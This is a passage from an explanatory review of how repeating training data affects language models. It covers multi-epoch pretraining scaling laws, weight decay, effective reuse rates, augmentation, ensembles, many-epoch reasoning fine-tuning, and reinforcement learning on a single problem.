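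Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to put extra computation into more epochs rather than more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to another group's training runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-epoch runs. With refitted constants, which explained 99%, the effective-data formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

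### How close is this to a stability bound?

The penalty resembles the convex bound for SGD, which is proportional to ηT/n. Both increase with more epochs on a given dataset, and both decrease with more unique data if the number of steps is fixed. At a fixed number of epochs, however, the simple penalty falls as 1/n, while the convex bound with a constant step size does not fall. The penalty is also proportional to model size, which does not appear in the bound.

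The two also describe different quantities: the bound limits the generalisation gap, while the penalty is the extra test loss compared with training on fresh data. Lovelace and colleagues chose the penalty's form by examining how this extra loss varied across their runs, not by deriving it from the bound. Linear regression is a closer parallel. When n is well above d, a converged model has an excess test loss of about σ²d/(2n) from label noise, which contains the same ratio of parameters to data. But the parameters of a language model do not act as d independent directions, so this is at most a hint about the cause.

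*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) uses quantities closer to those in the stability theorems. It studies a small specialist dataset repeated many times within a larger pretraining mixture, and fits one power law to the falling training loss and another to the growing gap between training and test loss. Their sum is the test loss, which falls and then rises.

The gap between the loss on held-out text and the loss on training text is a poor guide on its own, because changing the order of the repeats can shrink the gap while making the model worse. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary epochs with runs that repeated each portion of the data several times in a row before moving to the next. Repeating portions in a row raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text, whereas four ordinary epochs typically raise it by about 0.01. It also nearly closed the gap, probably because the models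 had forgotten much of the earlier text. The convex bound is the same for both orders because it depends only on how often SGD uses each example.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay stops the convex stability bound from growing, which suggests that it should make repetition safer. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 made P about 29 times smaller than at the standard setting. Switching to a more heavily filtered text collection changed P by only 5%.

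Strong weight decay raises the loss when data are plentiful. The fitted floor E rose from 1.84 to 2.05 at a weight decay of 1.0, and to 2.79 at 3.0. Strong decay therefore helps only when there is enough computation to repeat scarce data many times. Lovelace and colleagues trained models on 250 million unique tokens, using the model size that their formula predicted to be best for each amount of computation. When they increased the computation from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations, perplexity fell from 22.9 to 20.3 with strong decay, but only from 23.4 to 23.1 with standard decay.

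Kim and colleagues had already found that, with only 200 million training tokens, the best weight decay for models of 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters was 3.2, more than 30 times the standard setting. At the standard setting, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the number of epochs. When they also tuned weight decay, larger models were consistently better.

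### Do larger datasets tolerate more epochs?

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* measures the benefit of repetition by the effective reuse rate. This is the factor by which a dataset of n examples would have to grow for a single pass to match K epochs on the original, when each training run uses its best constant step size. If three epochs on a million examples are as good as one pass over 2.8 million, the effective reuse rate is 2.8.

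In linear regression, we can see why the rate first grows with K and then stops. To learn the slowest direction in T steps, SGD needs a step size of about ln T/(2λT), where λ is the smallest curvature. The random choice of examples then leaves an excess test loss of about ησ²/4 times the sum of the curvatures. Doubling the number of epochs allows steps that are nearly half as long, which nearly halves this excess, just as doubling the data would. The effective reuse rate is therefore close to K at first. But the noise in the n labels leaves an excess of σ²d/(2n) that no number of passes can remove. Equating the one-pass excess with this floor gives a ceiling on the rate of about

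(average curvature/smallest curvature) × (ln n)/4.

If the average curvature is ten times the smallest, the ceiling is about 35 for a million examples and 52 for a billion. Larger datasets can therefore benefit from more repetition, although the ceiling grows slowly. This growth depends on keeping the step size constant. With suitably shrinking steps, a single pass is more efficient, and the ceiling is of the order of the condition number however large n is.

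The ceiling grows faster, as a power of n, when the data has a few common features, many rare ones and no label noise. This is probably because a larger dataset contains more rare features that appear too few times for SGD to learn in one pass. Repeating the data lets SGD finish learning them, but does not help with features missing from the data.

The same work includes a test of a 300-million-parameter language model trained on 0.2 to 2 billion unique tokens with a constant step size. With one billion unique tokens, the effective reuse rate fell to three quarters of the number of epochs after about five epochs. Larger datasets reached this point later, but the difference across the tenfold range of dataset sizes was less than two epochs.

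Chai and Xiong reached a compatible result by comparing repeated tokens with fresh ones. In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when training processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Model size had little effect on these figures.

Larger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of unique data is fixed. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique data in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs stayed close to 4 on general web text. Both results follow from the ratio of model size to unique data, d/n, which grows with model size only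 when the unique data is fixed.

The evidence conflicts on how dataset size affects the best number of epochs. Yang and colleagues' language models reached their lowest validation loss after fewer epochs on the larger dataset. The formula from Lovelace and colleagues predicts the reverse for a fixed model, and in the example above, four times as much unique text would move the minimum from about 8 epochs to about 10. Differences in model size or step-size schedule could explain the conflict. Chai and Xiong trained a separate model for each number of epochs, shrinking the step size on a schedule matched to the run's length, and warn that comparing checkpoints from partway through longer runs can give the wrong ranking.

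### Making repeats less repetitive

Varying how repeated text is presented can help a model learn more from it. Chai and Xiong randomly varied how the text was divided into tokens, so that the same sentence gave a different sequence in each epoch. This raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte after 4 epochs but lowered it by 0.154 after 16. The altered text is harder to learn from, so varying it helps only when the model would otherwise overfit.

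Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, report a similar effect in networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks without built-in rotational symmetry needed data augmentation to avoid overfitting when they trained for tens of epochs. With augmentation, their error continued to follow the scaling law for fresh data. Networks with the symmetry built in did not need augmentation.

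Ordinary language models always predict the next token from the ones before it, whereas diffusion language models typically learn to restore text after random tokens have been removed. Each epoch therefore gives a diffusion model a different problem, which is a form of data augmentation. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the effective-data formula to compare the two kinds of model and found an advantage for diffusion when unique data are scarce. The number of useful epochs thus depends partly on the training objective, and the figures for ordinary models may not apply to diffusion models.

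Another option is to train several models on the same data and average their outputs. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to unlimited model size or an unlimited number of models to estimate the lowest loss that each method could reach on 200 million tokens.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training, best tested size and epochs | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
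| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 |

They estimated that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the last result. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that they actually trained was equivalent to standard training on 3.75 times as much data.

The best members of a large ensemble were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each one overfitted more. Averaging can cancel errors that vary with the random seed, but not errors that all the models learn from the same data. Kim and colleagues cite another explanation, in which each model learns only some of the useful features and the ensemble combines them.

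Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model can learn to imitate it. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

### Fine-tuning for many epochs

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want. These datasets are much smaller, and developers often train on them for several epochs. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) examined whether repeating data works better than adding more when the number of steps is fixed. They fine-tuned pretrained models on worked solutions, many of them thousands of tokens long, and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Every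 run in the table took 51,200 steps with one example per step.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

With more epochs of training, Olmo3-7B's loss on held-out solutions rose substantially while its accuracy improved. By the usual test-loss criterion the model was overfitting, even though it was better at the task. Its accuracy levelled off at about the point where it could predict almost every token of its training examples. The smallest model reached this point sooner and then got worse.

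Part of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers. After one epoch, they completed 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so accuracy can rise a great deal without better reasoning. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may draw out abilities from pretraining rather than teach new ones, but they regard the cause as an open question.

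More data still helped at a fixed number of epochs if the solutions were good. In a separate experiment with solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the dataset from 400 to 1,600 examples at 16 epochs raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. With solutions from a much weaker model, the same increase made almost no difference.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on one selected mathematics problem. In their form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including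 this one, gave the same accuracy.

The model was answering this problem correctly almost every time before step 100, but its average accuracy on six sets of test problems rose by 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000. In another run, the model trained only on a problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. It again mastered the problem before step 100, and test accuracy rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore narrowed during repeated training on one problem, as it does in grokking. Wang and colleagues distinguish this effect from grokking because the improvement came mainly from the reward and did not depend on weight decay.

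The model did eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps, its answers to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

Even with a dataset of one problem, the training data varied, because the model wrote 1,024 new answers at every step. It had made over a million attempts before it overfitted. The stability bounds don't cover this kind of training, because the model generates its own examples and their distribution changes as it learns.

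The model also learned little mathematics from the sail problem. Before training, it could already reliably do every step except the final cube root, and most of its answers were close to the official one. Some of the improvement on test problems came from presenting answers in the expected format. When Wang and colleagues trained the model only to make its output more varied, with no reward for correct answers, accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the rise from 36.0% to 73.6% seen with the sail problem.

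### Drawing out abilities or adding them?

Later experiments support the view that this kind of training can work by strengthening what a model already does. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a model trained on single problems using its own answers as labels. Most of these labels were wrong, yet the model began to correctly answer two other problems that it had previously got wrong. The test covered only two problems, but the result is hard to explain as learning from the content of the training data.

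If training only raises the probability of answers a model can already produce, it could also make rare but correct ones disappear. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. The paper links this reduction to models staying close to their pretrained state and overfitting to their early experience.

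Controlled experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggest that reinforcement learning carries a skill over to a new context only if the pretraining data included that context, although about 1% of the data was enough. On harder tasks, the models also produced solutions with different structures from those they had learned in the original context, so they were not just repeating old answers.

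*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) makes the condition more precise. In its artificial tasks, a model learned a new action if the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success that used the action was high enough. One can estimate this number before training. When it was near the threshold, chance decided whether the model learned the action, so a single training run could be misleading in either direction.
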